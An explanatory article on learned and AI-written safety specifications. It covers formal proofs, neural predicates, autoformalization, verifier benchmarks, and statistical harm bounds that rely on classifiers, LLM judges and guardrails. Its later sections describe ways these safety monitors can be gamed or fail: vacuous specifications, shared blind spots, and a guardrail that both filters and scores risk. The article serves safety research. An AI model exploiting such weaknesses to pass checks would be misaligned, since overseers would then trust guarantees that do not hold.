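# Learned and AI-written safety specifications

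## What a formal guarantee promises and where the specification comes in

A safety specification is a precise, machine-checkable statement of which behaviours of a system are acceptable. Engineers have traditionally written these by hand, for software whose job is narrow enough to describe completely. Learned and AI-written specifications are an attempt to extend the practice to open-ended tasks, such as giving advice or driving through a city. Either a trained neural network supplies part of the definition of "acceptable", or a language model translates a plain-English description into a formal language.

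The purpose of a specification is to support a formal guarantee, which is a proof that a system meets the specification under stated assumptions, or a proved bound on the probability that it does. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as a mathematical proof "exhaustively checked at the level of the foundations of math", in practice by a computer. Computer scientists have wanted such proofs about programs since Turing, but they rarely got them because proving a program correct took far more labour than writing it. In AI safety, this idea is called guaranteed safety. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes it as designing AI systems that are certain to meet their specification, or that meet it with a guaranteed probability.

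### A small example

For example, a controller might fill a 100-litre water tank. Once a minute it reads a gauge. If the level is 90 litres or less, it opens an inlet valve for that minute. Otherwise it keeps the valve shut. The controller is the *system*. The *specification* is that the level never exceeds 100 litres.

Any proof about the controller also requires a *world model*, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings. Here it has four parts: the gauge is accurate, the tank starts with at most 100 litres in it, an open valve lets in at most 5 litres a minute, and a shut valve lets in none. People draw off water as they please, which can only lower the level.

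The *proof* goes minute by minute. Suppose the level is at most 100 litres when a minute begins. If it is 90 or less, the valve opens and the level can rise to at most 95. If it is above 90, the valve stays shut and the level cannot rise. Either way, the level is still at most 100 when the minute ends. Since it was at most 100 when the first minute began, it never goes higher. Proofs about real software often use this method, called induction, although the property that each step preserves, the invariant, is usually much harder to find.

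A *verifier* is the program that checks a system, or a proof about it, against a specification, so no one has to trust the proof's author. In *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Tegmark (2025) compares a proof to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise, and says a proof checker is 300 lines of Python.

The cellar can still flood if grit holds the valve open, because the world model was then false and a proof that relies on it gives no protection. The tank can also run dry and the boiler it feeds burn out, even if the world model was true, the proof was valid and the controller met its specification. A controller that never opened the valve would meet it too. The specification contains only a water level and the number 100, so the proof does not cover the owner's wish for a working water supply. Every formal guarantee is relative to its specification in this way,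 however good the proof.

Guarantees can also be probabilistic. Suppose the valve sticks open in any given year with probability at most 1 in 10,000, and the rest of the world model holds. Overflow requires a stuck valve, so the probability of an overflow in a year is also at most 1 in 10,000.

### The two-term bound

Let V be the event that a system violates its specification over some period, and let H be the event that it does harm, as the people affected would judge harm. Harm happens either along with a violation or without one:

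P(H) = P(H and V) + P(H and not V)

Harm with a violation is one way for a violation to occur, so the first term on the right cannot be larger than P(V). This gives

**P(harm) ≤ P(specification violated) + P(harm although specification met)**

The derivation uses only the rules of probability and holds for any system and any specification. A proof reduces the first term. The second term measures the *intent–specification gap*, the difference between what people want and what the specification requires, by the harm that occurs even when the system meets the specification.

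Suppose a proof caps the first term at one in a million, while one run in a hundred does harm that the specification permits. The bound is then 0.010001. A proof a thousand times tighter would lower it only to 0.010000001, a negligible improvement.

Strictly, a proof bounds the chance of a violation only where the world model holds. Write A for the event that the model's assumptions are true, and suppose the proof shows that P(V given A) is at most ε. Then P(V) ≤ ε + P(not A). In the tank example ε is zero, so P(V) is at most the chance of a bad gauge, a stuck valve or some other departure from the model. Modeling the world for AI systems that act in open environments is a large problem in its own right. The two-term bound counts errors in the world model in its first term, P(V), so its second term concerns only the specification.

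A verifier cannot compute the second term because that term involves harm, and a verifier works only with what someone has written in a formal language. A complete formal definition of harm would close the gap, since the specification could then forbid harm itself. Without one, people can sample runs that met the specification and check them for harm. If they inspect 10,000 randomly chosen runs and find none, standard statistics put the rate of harm among such runs below about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence, provided that later use resembles the sample. This estimate from testing is useful, but it is several orders of magnitude weaker than what a proof can offer for the first term.

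Forbidding everything would also reduce the second term to zero, so the bound should be read alongside a measure of how much harmless behaviour the specification rules out. The two terms depend on each other. Adding the clause "the level never falls below 10 litres" to the tank's specification makes a dry tank a violation, which shrinks the gap. But the theorem is then false, because people may draw off any amount. To make it true again, the engineer must assume some limit on demand, and that assumption can fail. This moves part of the risk from the second term to the first, where a proof can at least address it and the assumption is stated explicitly.

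### Proofs have become cheap

For most of the history of formal verification, the proof took the most work. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave off-the-shelf language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for a program that meets each one, with a proof that it does. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean. In November 2025 Tegmark, who worked on the benchmark, reported these rates and said that success in Dafny on an easier task, proving an existing program correct, had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. The 96% pools the successes of several models. The best single model reached about 89%, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026).

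These rates are already out of date. When VeriContest, a set of programming-contest problems in Rust, was published in May 2026, the best model tested, GPT-5.5, produced an acceptable proof on its first attempt for 13.95% of them. By October, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had reported proofs for all 1,007 problems. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote them in about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 each. The two results are not directly comparable, because the later one used a newer model, allowed repeated attempts and produced proofs in Lean instead of Verus, with a tool the team had built. But the team also tried Opus 5.5 under the benchmark's original Verus protocol, on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, and the model failed on only one, so the new tool cannot account for most of the improvement.

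Other groups have had similar results. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) used an off-the-shelf model with no extra training. Their system proved 669 of the 672 university competition problems in PutnamBench and proved or refuted all 189 program-verification tasks in VERINA. They then had to build a harder test, on which the system proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 machine-generated statements about translated Rust programs, with half an hour for each.

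Whole software projects remain difficult too. In *Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents must write and prove entire multi-module repositories, the strongest configuration completed 27 of 43. The strongest agents met over 80% of the individual specifications, but failed to find the invariants that the modules share and to keep the whole repository consistent. So proof takes little effort for single functions but still takes much more for large systems. That difference may well not last, given how much other results have improved.

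An example from mathematics is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released on 20 November 2026, found with Anthropic's Claude and written as 17 million lines of Lean. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, recompiled all 175,187 files, ran them through two independently written checkers and found no errors. Nobody had to read the 17 million lines, but people did have to examine the theorem's statement closely. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, lists four criteria. Two concern the validity of the code and the proof. The other two are that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted beforehand, and that the theorem in Alpöge's files is exactly that statement. To check this last criterion, volunteers put the statement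 in a separate file and used two independent tools to compare it with the proved theorem.

### Where hand-written specifications run out

In Tegmark's scheme, the AI writes the program and the proof, and the human writes the specification. The human part was easy for the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians had long agreed on what the hypothesis means. Writing a specification is often harder, even within mathematics. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, includes the example of a two-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. In that statement, a, b and c are whole numbers, n is at least 3, and aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. Lean accepts the statement as well formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

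That error would come to light as soon as someone tried to prove the statement. The opposite error is more dangerous, because if a statement is too weak, the proof goes through and nothing looks wrong. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. Among the 290 theorems with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, the headline theorem in the code is a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the Lean code compiled could easily have concluded that it proved the paper's main theorem.

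Long statements are also hard to check. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom proved by machine, depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions. According to Xena, no human is known to claim to have checked all the important ones, and the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom managed to prove it. This inference is reasonable for a theorem that mathematicians already believed on other grounds, since a mistake in the definitions would probably have made the formal statement false. It does not carry over to safety, because a proof that an AI system meets its specification could succeed either because the system is safe or because the specification requires too little.

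Specifications for ordinary software have the same defects on a smaller scale. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample from their benchmark by hand and found a handful of specifications that a trivial program could satisfy. Some had lost content in machine translation, and others were already incomplete when a human wrote them. On VeriContest, GPT-5.5 wrote a correct program from an English description 92% of the time but an adequate specification 48% of the time, even though these are contest problems with exact right answers.

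"Harmful advice", an example from the 2024 proposal that set out guaranteed safe AI as a research programme, has no such answer. An assistant outputs a string of characters, so a specification would have to define which strings are acceptable replies to each possible conversation. A list of forbidden words would not work, because a warning against mixing bleach and ammonia contains the same words as a suggestion to mix them. The harm also depends on who is asking. "Stop taking the tablets" is sound advice for one patient and fatal for another, and the dose that helps an adult may kill a child. A definition that covered such cases would need to include much of medicine, as well as law, finance and everything else that people ask about.

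Yet most people can recognise harmful advice in most cases. In a passage about turning knowledge into verified code, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the example of a physicist who could program a rocket's steering but could not write down how they recognise their own mother. Machine learning is good at reproducing the second kind of ability from examples, so one idea is to use a trained model in place of the missing definition.

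### Levels of specification

The 2024 proposal ranks ways of specifying safety from level 0 to level 7. Learned and AI-written specifications belong at levels 2, 4 and 5.

At level 2 the specification is a natural-language rule, such as "Never give harmful advice", and a black-box AI system interprets it. A *language-model judge*, a language model that reads an output and usually a written rule, decides whether the output is acceptable. The judge's verdict is the only part of this process that a theorem can refer to, so the most one could prove is something like "with probability at least 0.999, the judge accepts the reply". Any harmful reply that the judge accepts counts toward the second term of the bound.

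A level 4 specification is a logical formula in which some terms are neural networks. Each of these terms is a *learned predicate*, a trained network whose yes-or-no output serves as part of the specification. A rule for a car might use one for "a stop sign is visible". For the assistant, a rule could be that if the user is a child and the reply recommends a drug, then the reply refers the user to a doctor. Anyone can read this rule and dispute it, but nobody can tell from reading it when the networks for "is a child", "recommends a drug" and "refers to a doctor" will output yes. At this level, the networks do the *grounding*, which means deciding whether a symbol is true of an actual image, text or action.

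At level 5, an AI system synthesises parts of the specification and humans audit them. A typical method is *autoformalization*, in which an AI model translates natural language into a formal language. The finished specification may contain no neural network, in which case a verifier can treat it exactly like a hand-written one. But it may still not be *faithful*, meaning that it may not require the same thing as the English requirement. At worst it is *vacuous*, meaning that a system can meet it trivially, so a proof that the system meets it is uninformative.

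The same English requirement can therefore go wrong in different places. An auditor who reads a level 5 specification closely might spot a missing clause before anyone runs the system. The errors of a judge or a learned predicate are spread through millions of numerical weights, and in practice people find them by trying inputs. But a judge can give some verdict on a case its designers never thought of, while a formula covers only what its author put into it. Researchers disagree about whether a guarantee relative to any of these specifications should be called a guarantee, and much depends on how large the second term is for each.

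## Neural classifiers used as predicates in a logical specification

The rule "the car brakes for stop signs" is simple except for the term "stop sign", which is hard to define. A stop sign can be near or far, tilted, faded or half hidden by a branch, and a formula over raw pixels would have to cover every such case. Anyone who could write that formula could use it to detect stop signs and would not need machine learning. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) makes the general point that developers who could formalise correctness exactly would probably not need a neural network.

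In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) proposed keeping the specification in logic and using a second neural network for the term that is hard to define. As far as they knew, nobody had tried this. The level 4 specifications in the 2024 proposal have the same structure.

### The stop-sign property

Suppose a network f steers a car. It takes an image x from the front camera and outputs "left", "right", "accelerate" or "decelerate". A developer trains a second network g for the single task of recognising stop signs, so that it outputs "yes" or "no". Xie and colleagues call g a *specification network*. It is a learned predicate, and with it the rule becomes

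**if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate**

A proof has to establish this for every possible image x, including images that nobody has ever collected.

Most earlier work on verifying neural networks dealt with properties that can be stated without a second network. Local robustness, for instance, means that the network gives the same answer for a given photograph and every image within a small distance of it. A fairness property might require that changing only an applicant's sex never changes a credit decision. People can write both as short constraints on numbers.

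To state the richer properties, Xie and colleagues designed the Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language. It borrows its layout from Hoare logic, a notation from 1969 for stating what a program does. The stop-sign rule looks like this:

{x₁ = x₂}  y₁ ← f(x₁) ∧ y₂ ← g(x₂)  {y₂ = yes → y₁ = decelerate}

The first pair of braces contains the precondition, which here is that both networks receive the same image. The middle part calls the networks and stores their outputs. The last pair of braces contains the postcondition, which must be true of the outputs whenever the precondition is true of the inputs. A property can call several specification networks, or the same network more than once. Local robustness, for example, calls f on the original photograph and again on the altered one.

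Xie and colleagues suggest three ways to obtain the specification network g. Developers could train their own, researchers and companies could publish theirs as they now publish datasets, or regulators and testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV could issue reference networks for a whole industry.

### From two networks to one formula

The proof method translates both networks into logic and passes the result to a solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or shows that none exist. Most neurons in the networks concerned are ReLUs (rectified linear units). Such a neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If Y stands for the sum and X for the output, the neuron becomes three constraints:

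Y = w₁X₁ + … + wₙXₙ

Y ≤ 0 → X = 0

Y > 0 → X = Y

Joining the constraints for all of f's neurons gives a formula φ_f that is true exactly when every variable has the value that f would compute. The same construction turns g into φ_g. The whole property is then

ψ = (precondition ∧ φ_f ∧ φ_g) → postcondition

The network satisfies the property if ψ is true for all values of the variables. Solvers look for single solutions, so they work on the negation:

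¬ψ = precondition ∧ φ_f ∧ φ_g ∧ ¬postcondition

For the car, ¬ψ describes an image for which g outputs "yes" and f outputs something other than "decelerate". Any such image the solver finds is a counterexample. If ¬ψ is unsatisfiable, no such image exists and the property holds.

In a toy example, the "image" is a single number x between 0 and 1, the redness of the scene. The car network brakes when ReLU(x − 0.4) is above zero, and the specification network outputs "yes" when ReLU(x − 0.6) is above zero. To satisfy the negated formula, x would have to be greater than 0.6 and at most 0.4, which is impossible, so the property holds. If the specification network's threshold were 0.3, the solver could return x = 0.35, where the specification network outputs "yes" and the car does not brake.

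Theorem 1 in the paper mistakenly states that f satisfies the property if and only if ¬ψ is *satisfiable*. It adds in parentheses that ψ is then valid, which requires ¬ψ to be unsatisfiable. This is only a slip, since the paper's background section gives the correct version, but a tool that followed the theorem literally would certify exactly the networks that fail.

Logically, it makes no difference whether a formula contains one network or five, so Xie and colleagues could reuse Marabou, an existing solver for neural networks. They extended its input language, made it track which variable belonged to which network, and changed how it reports counterexamples. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) now gives verification tools a standard way to pose such questions, with a new version of the field's common query language that lets one query refer to several networks. Under the old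 version, people had to merge the networks into one file first, so the file they verified was not the one they deployed.

Many solvers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but the deployed network computes with rounded, floating-point numbers, so a proof about the real-number version may not hold for the deployed one. The new language from Roy and colleagues also lets users explicitly permit real-number reasoning in a query, which at least records the assumption.

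### Fifty proofs in 2,200 tasks

Xie and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers, not on cars. They used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and ten classes from a benchmark of German traffic signs, whose images they shrank to 16 by 16 pixels to keep the problem tractable. They tested three properties over a range of thresholds with five repetitions, for a total of 2,200 tasks. Each task ran on an ordinary laptop processor with a time limit of half an hour.

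| Property | Handwritten digits | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| If the specification network detects class c, the classifier outputs c | Counterexamples, one timeout | Proved for every classifier |
| If the input resembles the training data and the classifier outputs c, its confidence is above a threshold | Counterexamples | Counterexamples |
| Two networks give nearly the same output on every input | Counterexamples | Counterexamples |

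Of the 2,200 tasks, 50 ended in proofs. Xie and colleagues attribute the many counterexamples to not having trained the networks to satisfy the properties. They wanted to show that existing solvers can handle such questions at all, and the experiment shows this.

The networks were tiny. In the proof that succeeded, the traffic-sign classifier had three hidden layers of 12 neurons each, and the specification network had three hidden layers of five. Each hidden neuron is a ReLU that is either on or off, so the 51 neurons allow up to 2⁵¹ combinations, or about two quadrillion. Solvers rule out most of these in bulk, but no known method avoids running time that grows exponentially in the worst case.

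It is also unclear how meaningful the 50 proofs are. Xie and colleagues believe that the low resolution of the images explains them, but some of the properties may instead have been vacuous. If a specification network never outputs "yes" for its class, the rule "if yes, then c" is true of any classifier. A solver could check for this by searching for an image for which the specification network outputs "yes". The paper reports no such check and does not give the accuracy of the specification networks.

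The second property has a different weakness. Xie and colleagues describe it in English as requiring the classifier to be *correct* with high confidence, but the formula requires only high confidence. A classifier that confidently mistook every 3 for an 8 could still satisfy it. To require correctness, the formula would need another predicate that gives the true class of an image.

### Restricting a proof to realistic inputs

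Almost every possible grid of pixels looks like random noise, so a property that covers all inputs covers mostly noise, and a solver searching for violations tends to find them there. When Xie and colleagues verified the confidence property without restricting the inputs, they often got random noise as counterexamples and could not identify one that looked close to a real digit. A developer learns little from a counterexample showing that a digit classifier is unsure about noise.

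Their remedy is a specification network of another type, an autoencoder. An autoencoder compresses its input to a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from the list. After training on digits it rebuilds digits well and most other things badly, so a large difference between the input and the reconstruction suggests that the input is unlike the training data. If y₂ is the reconstruction and d measures distance, the restricted property is

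{true}  y₁ ← f(x) ∧ y₂ ← g(x)  {d(x, y₂) ≤ ε → P(x, y₁)}

The original property P now has to hold only where the reconstruction error is at most ε. Xie and colleagues show two counterexamples that the solver found under this restriction, and both look far more like handwritten digits than noise.

The restriction also narrows the guarantee. If an autoencoder was trained on photographs taken in fair weather, a stop sign covered in wet snow may have a large reconstruction error. The proof would then not cover it, even though it is a real sign and a car should stop there. A larger ε would include the snowy sign, but also more noise. The choice of ε therefore determines which unusual situations the guarantee covers, and the formula does not show what those situations are.

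### Shared blind spots

Suppose a proof has succeeded, and f outputs "decelerate" on every image for which g outputs "yes". Suppose too that g misses 2% of real stop signs. The proof does not cover those, and all of f's remaining failures on stop signs must lie among them. The overall failure rate is therefore

(share of signs that g misses) × (share of those on which f fails)

If f fails on 3% of the signs that g misses, the total is 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.06%, or six signs in 10,000. But if the two networks share a blind spot, so that f fails on every sign that g misses, the total is 2%, or 200 signs in 10,000. The proof does not distinguish between these cases. In the two-term bound, the first term is zero because the specification is never violated, so the second term accounts for the entire failure rate.

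The 2% is still a ceiling, however bad f is. But somebody had to test g on labelled photographs to learn that it misses 2% of signs, and they could have tested f on the same photographs instead. The proof is worth the extra work mainly if many people can reuse g. A testing body could examine one specification network very thoroughly, and every manufacturer whose controller passed the proof could then rely on the ceiling without repeating the tests. However, the 2% applies only to signs like those in the test photographs. The miss rate of g could be far higher on signs deliberately altered to fool it, a problem discussed in a later section.

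Xie and colleagues advise training g on different data from f, preferably with a different architecture and training settings, so that the two networks do not make the same mistakes. Results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) suggest why the data matters. Two other traffic-sign networks, which had different designs but were both trained on German signs, had accuracies of 96% and 95% on German test images, 88% each on Belgian ones, and 82% and 84% on Chinese ones, even though the test used only sign types common to all three countries. A car network and a specification network both trained on German photographs would probably share some of this weakness, although these accuracies do not show whether two networks miss the same images.

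The advice is hard to follow because, to pass the proof, f must brake on every image for which g outputs "yes", including strange images on which g is wrong. Separately trained networks seldom agree so completely, as the counterexamples on handwritten digits illustrate. One fix is to keep training f on g's outputs until the solver finds no more disagreements, but f would then learn partly from g and could learn not to brake at real stop signs for which g outputs "no". Some signs, such as those in thick fog, are also hard for any network to recognize, however it was trained.

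### Detection before the proof begins

A specification network has to be small because it becomes part of the formula the verifier checks. *Talking with Verifiers* (Elboher, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by running the learned model first and giving the verifier only its result. The paper's main example is the requirement "The bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded." The beak's position varies between photographs, so no fixed set of pixels can represent it.

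The pipeline takes an English sentence, one photograph and the classifier to verify. A language model parses the sentence into an object, such as "bird beak", and an operation, such as "occlude". Grounding DINO, a vision model that finds objects from a text description, then draws a box around the beak. If the user rejects the box, the program returns "unknown" and stops. If the user accepts it, the program writes an ordinary local robustness property, which requires that masking the pixels in the box not change the classifier's answer. An existing verifier checks this property without modification.

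Elboher and colleagues measured the two learned steps on photographs of 200 bird species and on a table of German credit applicants, judging each result by hand. Parsing was right 85% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, the dataset and whether they were scoring the object or the operation. Finding the object in a bird photograph was much harder. The best of the four settings they tried was right in 55% of cases, and the worst in 23%. At least one setting was right in 83% of cases, but reaching that accuracy would require knowing which setting to use for each case.

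The pipeline therefore relies heavily on the user to check the box. With the best single setting, a perfectly careful user would reject the box in about 45% of cases and get no answer, while a careless user would sometimes get a valid proof about the wrong pixels. Elboher and colleagues did not test users, saying that a proper usability study was beyond the scope of their work. They conclude that the pipeline does not sacrifice soundness. This is true of the verifier, but it is true of the whole pipeline only if the user never approves a wrong box.

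Even with a perfect box, the formal property differs from the sentence in ways that a user who inspects only the box would not notice. The sentence requires the classifier to give the *correct* species, while the property requires it to give the same answer as before. The bird classifier in the experiment is right about 75% of the time, so on roughly a quarter of photographs a proof would establish that it keeps giving the wrong species when the beak disappears. A smaller error in the credit example changes "younger than 50" to "at most 50", which includes applicants who are exactly 50.

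The guarantees also differ in scope, since the stop-sign property covers all images in a single statement, whereas each proof about a beak covers one photograph. A developer can use the pipeline to examine a classifier on a few hundred bird photographs, but a car would need a new proof and a new approval for every camera frame.

Other researchers use vision-language models, which relate images to text, without aiming at a proof. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) builds on Conspec, a specification language whose predicates describe how strongly a concept is present in a network's representation of an image. *Fighting AI with AI* (2025) describes SemaLens, which uses a vision-language model such as CLIP to monitor and debug a separate vision model. SemaLens can map one model's internal representations onto the other's, which can help show whether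 the vision model misclassified an image because it extracted the wrong concepts or because it drew the wrong conclusion from the right ones. This can expose errors on particular images but gives no guarantee about others.

### Generative models as specifications

A generative model can define the inputs that a proof covers. It turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image, and small changes to the code produce meaningful changes in the image. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020) gives the example of an "is bald" classifier. Moving the code along a line turns the head in the picture, and the property requires the classifier's answer to stay the same along the whole line. The specification therefore doesn't have to describe how turning a head changes the pixels. *Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (2021) extended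 this idea from lines to whole neighbourhoods of a code.

A generator lets a verifier search over a few numbers instead of thousands of pixels. Three benchmarks in the 2026 competition work this way. In one, which has four inputs, a generator produces the camera view from a taxiing aircraft, and a controller uses it to steer. The best tools settled all 60 questions, with 59 proofs and one counterexample. In another, a generator slants handwritten digits before a classifier labels them, and the best tools settled all 72 questions, with 64 proofs.

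The third benchmark uses a generator that draws the road ahead with a vehicle at a requested distance. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the distance from the picture, and the property requires this estimate to stay close to the requested distance. The best tools settled 20 of 21 questions, eight of them with a proof. But because the picture and the estimate both come from learned models, a proof shows that the two networks agree, and a person looking at the picture could see a different distance. The two networks were also trained together, which is the opposite of what Xie and colleagues advise.

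A proof over everything a generator can produce does not cover images the generator leaves out, which might include a sign covered in stickers. The autoencoder has a similar problem with snow, but a generator's omissions are easier to look for because people can sample its images and inspect them.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

Marabou and similar solvers work through the on–off cases of individual neurons. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) lists methods like that of Xie and colleagues among those that cannot scale to large inputs and networks. The strongest current tools begin by calculating, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain each neuron's output. In the toy example, if x lies between 0.6 and 1, then x − 0.4 lies between 0.2 and 0.6, so the car brakes for every x in that range, and one calculation covers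 infinitely many inputs. When the ranges are too wide to decide the question, the tool splits the problem and tries again. Deciding such questions exactly is NP-hard, so, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains, tools that scale usually give up completeness. Their proofs are valid, but they sometimes return no answer.

In the main track of the 2026 competition, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions. It proved all 18 properties set for the largest network, VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. *Veriphi* (2026) reports results at a similar scale outside image recognition, for a 106-million-parameter model that assigns cargo to Airbus transport flights. Its tool proved the model robust to 5% changes in the problem data on 4 of 10 sampled problems.

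These networks are far larger than those of 2022, but the properties are local. Each VGG-16 proof covers small changes to some or all of the pixels in one photograph, while the stop-sign property covers every image. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty. On three traffic-sign networks with at most 1.8 million parameters, no tool proved any of 45 robustness properties, and the winner found counterexamples to 36. None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe uses a separately trained detector as a predicate, so the competition does not directly measure how far Xie and colleagues' method would now scale.

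The verifiers also need checking. Most competition tools only report that a property holds, whereas Lean produces a proof that a separate checker can examine. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported results from one tool, 58 from another, one from the winner and none from the runner-up, Vibecheck. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The organisers hope eventually to require a checkable proof for every property that a tool reports as true.

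Formal verification is still mostly impractical for language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies properties of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, but only for the attention computations in single early layers. Proving statements about every possible text is harder still. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of texts grows exponentially with length, and that a verifier that can only query the model must, in the worst case, try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens. A proof is practical only if the permitted inputs have structure that a verifier can exploit.

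The competition's language benchmark avoids this problem by verifying a much smaller network. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters then sorts the lists into two classes, for instance to screen medical questions. The best tools resolved all 1,080 verification problems for these classifiers, proving 418 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 662. The proofs apply only to the classifier, so they do not cover cases where the language model gives a harmful sentence numbers similar to those of harmless ones.

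## Harm classifiers and language-model judges as the definition of harm

No verifier can yet check every text that a large language model might write, so researchers who want a guarantee usually settle for a statistical one. They sample replies, have a classifier or a language-model judge label each one, and calculate an upper bound on how often the model's replies are labeled harmful. The calculation can be rigorous, but it defines harm as whatever the classifier or judge labels harmful.

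Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, are explicit about this. They begin with the set of all harmful replies up to a given length. Nobody could list that set, so they replace it with a *safety oracle* H, a function that returns 1 for harmful text and 0 for anything else. They assume nothing about how H works. It could be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. For a fixed prompt, they want to bound

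**p = P(H(reply) = 1)**

A language model picks each word partly at random, so one prompt can yield many replies. The probability that H flags the reply is p. Each certificate covers a single prompt, so a certificate for "How do I rob a bank?" does not cover the same question in other words.

### What a clean sample proves

The usual way to bound p is the Clopper–Pearson interval, a statistical method from 1934. Suppose H flags x of n independent replies. The upper limit p̄ is the rate at which a result of x flags or fewer would have probability α/2:

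Σₖ₌₀ˣ C(n,k) p̄ᵏ (1 − p̄)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = α/2

The lower limit solves the matching equation for x flags or more. Whatever the true p is, an interval constructed this way contains it with probability at least 1 − α. If H flags nothing, only the k = 0 term remains, and the upper limit is

p̄ = 1 − (α/2)^(1/n)

For 10,000 replies without a flag and 99% confidence, the upper limit on the flag rate is 1 − 0.005^(1/10,000), or about 0.053%. The first section's figure of 3 in 10,000 is lower because it assumes 95% confidence and a one-sided limit. The limit is roughly inversely proportional to the number of replies, so a limit of one in a million would take about 5.3 million replies without a flag.

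The 0.053% figure applies only to flagged replies. Any model would receive the same certificate if the oracle returned 0 for every text. The certificate limits only the first term of the two-term bound when the specification is "H does not flag the reply".

### Searching for rare flagged replies

When p is very small, sampling finds no flags and the lower bound is zero. Nazeri and colleagues get a lower bound above zero by treating all possible replies as a tree in which each branch adds one token (a word or part of a word) and the model assigns each branch a probability. If the first token has probability 0.001, the second has probability 0.02 after it, and H flags the two together, then flagged replies have a total probability of at least 0.00002. Adding the probabilities of all the flagged branches that a search has found gives a lower bound on p, because unexplored branches can only increase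 the total.

The search can use any heuristic without invalidating the resulting bound. Here, the heuristic is based on the model's internal activations. The method averages these over 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies, takes the difference between the two averages as a "harmful direction", and explores likely branches whose activations point that way. Given H, the bound holds with certainty, unlike the Clopper–Pearson limits.

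The lower bounds that the search proved are tiny. When Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, sampling found no flagged replies, while the search proved that p was at least 6 × 10⁻⁷ in its best setting. For Microsoft's Phi-4 and a similar question, the best bound was 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. The search also did much worse than sampling where flagged replies were common. In one test about bank robbery, sampling put p between 2.4% and 20.7%, and the search proved only that it was above 4 × 10⁻⁹. A safety guarantee needs an upper bound on p, but the search improves only the lower bound, which can show that a model is not perfectly safe. The upper bounds in these experiments ranged from 3.8% to 28.4%, because each run had a budget of only 1,000 tokens.

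In six of the seven experiments, H was a list of words. For the explosive, nitroglycerin, H flagged any reply that named one of three acids. One flagged reply listed glyceryl trinitrate as an ingredient, which is another name for nitroglycerin, so the recipe would have been useless. For one of the bank robbery prompts, the list included "gun" and "fire", so a refusal that mentioned guns would have counted as harmful.

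A judge would make fewer mistakes of this kind, but it may break the method's assumption that no continuation can make a harmful text harmless. A word list meets this condition because a banned word stays in the text. A judge might flag "Stop taking the tablets" and then accept "Stop taking the tablets only if your doctor agrees". The search would already have counted that whole branch as harmful, so its lower bound could exceed the true p. One could restore the guarantee by calling a reply harmful if the judge flags any beginning of it, but this is a stranger definition of harm, since it would count the second sentence about the tablets as harmful even though the judge accepts it.

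### When one guardrail both filters and measures

Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, certify a model together with its guardrail, a classifier that screens what the model writes. They define the risk of a reply y to a prompt x as

R(x, y) = 1 − G("safe" | x, y)

where G("safe" | x, y) is the probability that the guardrail assigns to the label "safe". Their system writes a reply one claim at a time. At the end of each claim it runs the guardrail, and if the score is too poor it deletes the claim and tries again. They then measure R on a calibration sample and derive an upper limit on it that holds with high probability. The theorem's notation suggests a limit on each reply, but the inequalities in the proof limit the average.

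In the tests, average risk stayed below the chosen limit of 0.10 in every configuration. This is unsurprising, because the same guardrail calculates the risk and determines which claims are kept. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, the basic version of the system produces exactly the model's original distribution of replies with the rejected ones removed. The remaining risk, as measured by the guardrail, is then zero.

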